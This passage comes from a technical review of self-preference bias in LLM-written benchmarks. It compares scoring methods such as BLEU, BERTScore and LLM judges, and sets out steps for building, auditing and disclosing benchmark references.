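| The two people | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| First person and Sabiá-4 | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Second person and Sabiá-4 | 87.0% | 0.64 |

Most of Sabiá-4's errors were lenient. Santos and colleagues argue that this is the better kind of error in a benchmark for ranking models, and they found no sign that Sabiá-4 favoured any model family.

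The sample is too small to settle that. Two hundred verdicts on five models come to about 40 per model. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, the difference in error rate between one model and the other four has a standard error of about 5 points, so the check would probably miss a difference of less than 10 points. The reviewers also used Sabiá-4's own criteria, so they tested its judging but not its choice of criteria.

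Sabiá-4 scored 8.60, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.10 and GPT-5.4 at 8.92. In the paper's breakdown by subject, it ranks eighth overall with 86.3 out of 100, and the six models below it are within 1.6 points. A bias of 2 points, less than half of GPT-5's bias toward itself on HealthBench, would be enough to explain Sabiá-4's lead over all six. Some of the researchers work for Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiá-4 and paid for the judging. They could have tested the ranking by having a second judge, from another developer, score the stored answers.

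### The same answers under several scores

The most useful study for choosing a metric would score the same answers with BLEU or BERTScore, with an LLM judge, and by checking each fact separately, with the author model among the models tested. No published study seems to do all of this and measure the author model's gain. ClimaQA comes close, but its factual accuracy metric gives one verdict on the whole answer, and all its references came from the same model. *EmbGen* (2026) used BLEU and a GPT-5 judge that was separate from the model that built the test, but it didn't check answers against a list of facts.

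*CRUD-RAG* shows that BLEU and fact recall can move in opposite directions. GPT-4 wrote reference summaries of Chinese news stories, and GPT-3.5 summarised the same events from retrieved passages. When Lyu and colleagues increased the passage size from 64 to 512, BLEU fell from 24.6 to 21.1, while fact recall rose from 44.0 to 50.3 percent. BERTScore rose from 88.1 to 88.9, and fact precision fell from 68.3 to 66.4 percent. The summaries were about a third longer, so they contained more of the required facts but also more words that weren't in the reference.

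A team that chose the passage size by BLEU would therefore pick the setting with the lowest fact recall. The experiment used one model for all the answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 scored higher because it wrote the references. GPT-4 was also among the models tested, so scoring the answers again with another model's references could measure any advantage.

### How the scoring methods compare

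In this table, E marks an entry based on a published measurement with the same or a closely related method, and R marks one based on reasoning alone. The author model is assumed to have written both the questions and the references.

| Scoring method | Question effect | Wording effect | Shared-error effect | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Possible (R) | Large (E, from related n-gram metrics) | Moderate (R) | None (R) |
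| BERTScore | Possible (R) | Smaller in points, but can still change ranks (R) | Small (R) | None, unless its network is related to a candidate (R) |
| LLM judge with the author's reference | Possible (R) | Small, unless the prompt rewards resemblance (R) | Possible, because judges often follow wrong references (E) | Varies by judge, sometimes large (E) |
| Facts from the author's reference, checked by an LLM | Possible (R) | Little from phrasing (R), but the choice of facts can favour the author (E) | Large on each faulty item (R) | Varies by judge, sometimes large (E) |
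| Claims checked against source documents by an LLM | Possible (R) | None (R) | Small if the sources are right (R) | Possible (R) |
| Short exact answers, checked by a program | Possible, but small in most tests (E) | Almost none (R) | Possible, and the largest part of the bias in multiple-choice tests (E) | None (R) |

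## Building or repairing a benchmark

A team building a new benchmark can prevent most self-preference bias by deciding early who or what will write the questions and reference answers, which models to test and how to score them. If the benchmark is already finished, the team can rescore a sample of the stored answers to measure how much the references favour the model that wrote them.

### Six steps for a new benchmark

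| Step | Main cost | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the author model and its family out of the candidates | The benchmark can't rank those models | All three effects |
| 2. Choose a scoring method that suits the type of question | Preparing facts, tests or judges | Wording effect |
| 3. Set the same length and format for references and answers | Discarding some generated text | Part of the wording effect |
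| 4. Take references from several families | Generating more answers | Wording effect, and part of the shared-error effect |
| 5. Have people or an outside model check the references | Expert time | Shared-error effect |
| 6. Score each model without its own family's references | Candidates face slightly different references | Wording and shared-error effects |

Step 1 is the most effective, because a model excluded from the benchmark can't gain from it. The exclusion should also cover models that were probably trained on output from the model that wrote the test, since they may share its wording. An older model that nobody needs to rank could write the test instead, if it is good enough. Loem and colleagues estimated that only 2 percent of the Khmer answers by Qwen3-30B-A3B were valid and passed the team's automatic filters. At that rate, getting 40 valid references for one question would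 take about 2,000 attempts. For Gemma-4-31B, the estimate was 30 percent, which would mean about 130 attempts.

If the model that writes the benchmark must also be a candidate, people should write the questions instead, or several model families should each write an equal share. Splitting the questions among families reduces the question effect, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Steps 4 to 6 then deal with the references.

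The scoring method in step 2 depends on what a correct answer looks like. These choices follow from the comparison of methods in the previous section:

| Type of question | Scoring method |
|---|---|
| Number, name, date or multiple choice | A program compares the answer with the stored one |
| Code | A program runs tests |
| Explanation with definite content | An outside judge checks a list of facts taken from the source text |
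| Translation or summary | BERTScore or a trained metric with references from several families, plus one measure that uses no reference |
| Advice or creative writing | Judges from several families, none of which scores its own family |

BLEU is best kept as a secondary measure. *BLEUBERI* compared it with reward models (networks trained to predict human preferences) on 18,219 pairs of chatbot answers. BLEU agreed with the reward models best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics, probably because the same mathematical result can be written in many ways.

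Step 3 matters because a difference in length can hide differences in quality. In *BLEUBERI*, references by Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and BLEU's choices between two answers matched people's 69.5 percent of the time. With references by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 1.6 times as long, they matched over 72 percent of the time. Across all the reference authors, BLEU tended to agree with people less often as the length difference grew (a correlation of −0.78).

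A word limit alone leaves each model's style in place, so it helps to show every model the same human-written examples. Imajo and colleagues did this for the references and the test answers in their Japanese benchmark. They also scored one human-written answer per question. On Fluency, the part of the score that rewards phrases common in the references, the human answers scored 1.16, against 0.95 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.92 for GPT-4o. Models wrote all the references, so the examples probably pulled the references' style towards that of the human answers.

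In step 4, a fixed number of references covers more phrasings of an answer if several model families write them. Loem and colleagues took answers from one family and measured what share of their three-character sequences also appeared in references by other families. With 40 references per question, this share rose from 59 percent when one family wrote the references to 74 percent when eight did. With only 20 references, it stopped rising at four families, so a small benchmark gains little from using more than four.

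Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, can add variety but make more mistakes. With about 20 Khmer references per question, the base version of Gemma-4-31B covered 58 percent of the runs, compared with 48 percent for the assistant version. But only 16 percent of the base model's answers were valid and passed the filters, about half the assistant's share.

Automatic filters can't replace the check in step 5. Loem and colleagues' keyword rules removed 7,240 Khmer answers, far more than the filters for format, duplicates and length combined. But a team member read a sample of Gemma's answers that had passed all the filters and found that only 52 percent of those in Khmer were correct, complete and properly spelled, compared with 75 percent in Japanese.

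Imajo and colleagues read the answers to each question and wrote rules to remove those with the mistakes they found. For example, the hands of a clock overlap 22 times a day, so they deleted answers that said 11 or 23. This is practical when one rule can clean thousands of references. Checking each reference directly is simpler for a benchmark with one reference per question.

An outside model can reduce the number of references an expert has to read if it answers each question before seeing the reference, since judges often follow a wrong reference. Suppose 10 of 100 references are wrong, and the outside model repeats two of those mistakes and gets nine of the other 90 questions wrong. It then disagrees with 17 references, of which eight are wrong and nine are correct, so an expert who reads only those 17 finds eight of the ten mistakes.

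Step 6 is for benchmarks written by models that are also candidates. Leaving out only a model's own references isn't enough, because references from related models can raise its score too, as the Khmer results showed. The exclusion can also make the comparison slightly unfair. Suppose models X, Y and Z each write references, X and Y are equally good, and every model scores 6 points higher on X's references. Y's average includes those easier references and X's doesn't, so Y leads by 3 points. A team can avoid this by comparing X and Y only on Z's references.

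### What extra references achieved in experiments

Translation researchers began adding references to make metrics agree better with human judgments, not to remove the advantage of a model that wrote the reference. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each sentence's single human reference ten times, following a different instruction each time, such as to change the sentence structure or use less formal language. They tested the references on systems from a 2022 translation contest and gave each translation its best score against any of the 11 references. This table shows the percentage of system pairs that a metric ranked in the same order as human experts did.

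| Metric | Human reference only | With ten GPT-3.5 rewrites | With ten plain GPT-3.5 paraphrases | With ten Llama 2 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| chrF | 75.9 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| BERTScore | 77.4 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| COMET | 82.8 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |

BLEU improved most, and with the GPT-3.5 rewrites it did about as well as BERTScore did with one reference. More rewrites helped further, but the gains for neural metrics levelled off, and Tang and colleagues suggest that using more than 20 references is probably not worthwhile. They also warn that rewriting can distort technical terms in fields such as medicine.

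In *Towards Multiple References Era*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated new translations to use as references and selected them for accuracy and diversity. According to Loem and colleagues, this also improved agreement with human judgments. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* found that using up to seven human references per passage helped every metric it tested, even when the translators differed in quality. It recommends spending a limited budget on both the quality and the number of references.

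*BLEUBERI* later tested BLEU on 889 chatbot prompts, each with two answers, one of which a person had chosen as better. With five model-written references, BLEU agreed with the person 74.2 percent of the time, only about two points more than with a single reference by a strong model. With references by the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, agreement was 60.9 percent, below the 65.1 percent from always choosing the longer answer. *References Matter* (2025) found that, for summaries of news and other texts, using a different set of human references could change how word-overlap metrics ranked systems, even when each set contained several references. BERTScore's rankings were among the most stable.

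These results measure agreement with people and don't show whether the models that wrote the references gained. Any gain depends partly on how a team combines the scores from different references. Suppose model A scores 30 on its own references and 20 on those by each of three other models. Taking the best score preserves A's whole 10-point advantage, while taking the average, 22.5, reduces it to 2.5 points. BLEU's built-in method is closer to taking the best score because it accepts a match with any reference.

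Evidence is mixed on whether the average or the best score is more accurate. *References Matter* found that average ROUGE scores gave more stable rankings than best scores. Tang and colleagues found the average slightly better than the best score for ranking systems with BERTScore (83.2 against 82.1 percent) but worse for judging single translations. The average is the safer choice when a benchmark ranks the models that wrote it.

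### Why paraphrases keep the author's style

When an author model paraphrases its own references, it mostly adds phrases that it might also use in its test answers. Suppose there are three ways to phrase an answer. Model A uses them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and model B uses them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the time. If p_i is the chance that A uses phrasing i, and A writes m references independently, the chance that phrasing i appears among them is

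$$1-(1-p_i)^m.$$

Weighting these chances by how often each model uses each phrasing gives the share of its answers that match a reference:

| References | A's answers that match | B's answers that match |
|---|---|---|
| One by A | 46.0% | 21.0% |
| Three by A | 78.6% | 45.3% |
| Ten by A | 95.7% | 78.2% |
| One by A and one by B | 60.1% | 60.1% |

Two extra references by A widen its lead from 25 points to 33. With ten references by A, the lead is still 17 points, whereas a single reference by B removes it. A real author may also never use some phrasings, and adding more of its own paraphrases would not supply them.

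Model-written paraphrases also tend to stay close to the original. When Tang and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase sentences, it mostly replaced single words and kept the sentence structure. The ten separate instructions raised the average distance in meaning between the versions from 0.032 to 0.049. If the author model wrote the original reference, most of the paraphrases may therefore keep that model's sentence structure.

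A different model can change more of the author's style, but it adds its own. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, ten of the 11 references were GPT-3.5 rewrites. If GPT-3.5 had been a candidate, it could have gained an advantage even though people wrote the originals. It is therefore better to use rewriters that are not candidates, or to leave out each model's rewrites when scoring models from its family.

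### An audit of a finished benchmark

A team that has kept the candidates' answers can check its references cheaply:

1. Draw about 100 questions at random, with each topic represented in proportion.
2. Get new references from two strong outside models of different families, or from people. Give them the source text, instructions and length limit that the original author had.
3. Score all the stored answers against the original references and each new set, with the same metric settings.
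4. Calculate how much the author's lead over unrelated rivals shrinks with the new references, with a bootstrap interval, and list every model's rank before and after.
5. Read the questions on which the author lost most. They show whether it had gained from repeated phrases or from a mistake in the reference.

With two outside models, the audit needs only 200 new answers. If people write the references at ten minutes each, one set takes about 17 hours. The audit doesn't measure the question effect, because that would require new questions.

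The number of questions limits how small a gain the audit can find. If the change in the author's lead has a standard deviation of s between questions, the smallest gain that an audit of n questions will detect four times out of five is about

$$\frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt n},$$

with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For s = 25 BLEU points, as in the earlier example:

| Questions | Standard error | Smallest gain usually detected |
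|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

An audit of 100 questions would almost certainly detect a gain of 10 points or more, but it would detect a gain of 3 points only about one time in five. For BERTScore, s might be only 4 points, so an audit of the same size would usually detect a gain of 1.1 points, but even a gain that small could change the ranking.

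A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that the benchmark is free of self-preference bias. Suppose the author leads its closest rival by 3 points, and the audit estimates its gain at 2 points with an interval from −3 to 7. The author may or may not be the better model, so the team should treat the two as tied or audit more questions. If the audit finds a clear gain, the team can add the new references to the benchmark, write them for the remaining questions and apply step 6.

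### When a team can leave the bias alone

The gain an author gets from its own references does little harm when the differences in quality between models are much larger. If the author leads by 20 points and the interval for its gain ends at 7, it would still lead without that gain. A small gain also doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to separate strong models from weak ones.

The bias also matters little when a team compares retrieval settings and the same model writes all the answers. Van Elburg and colleagues found that such settings ranked much the same on GPT-4o's questions and references as on human ones. The exception was context precision, which measures whether the search puts the relevant passages first. The two rankings barely agreed on this measure, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.08. All the settings did well on GPT-4o's questions, but the setting that retrieved only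 one passage did clearly worse on most of the human tests. A team that relied on the model-written test might therefore retrieve too few passages, though this problem isn't self-preference.

When models score close together, their ranking needs an audit or new references, especially if one model wrote all the references as free prose. This also applies to comparisons between models from the same family, as the Khmer rankings showed.

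Low-resource languages need the most care, because Xu and colleagues found stronger bias there and repairs are harder. Loem and colleagues estimated that 0 to 30 percent of generated answers were usable in Khmer, compared with 29 to 68 percent in Japanese, though the two sets of questions were different. A second model brought in to write neutral references may therefore write poor ones. For a small test in such a language, it may be worth paying a native speaker to write the references.

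### What to disclose

Readers can judge the risk for themselves if the benchmark's report includes:

- the exact model that wrote, filtered or checked each part of the test, and the models that acted as judges
- the family of each author, judge and candidate, and any known training on another model's output
- the prompts, example answers and temperatures for references and test answers, and whether the author saw source text that the candidates did not
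- the average length of the references and of each candidate's answers
- the metric's settings, including smoothing for BLEU, the network and rescaling for BERTScore, and the way it combines several references
- how many references people checked, and how many of those they corrected or removed
- every candidate's score and rank with and without its own references, and without its whole family's, with intervals for the differences
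- the stored answers and all the references, so that others can rescore them.
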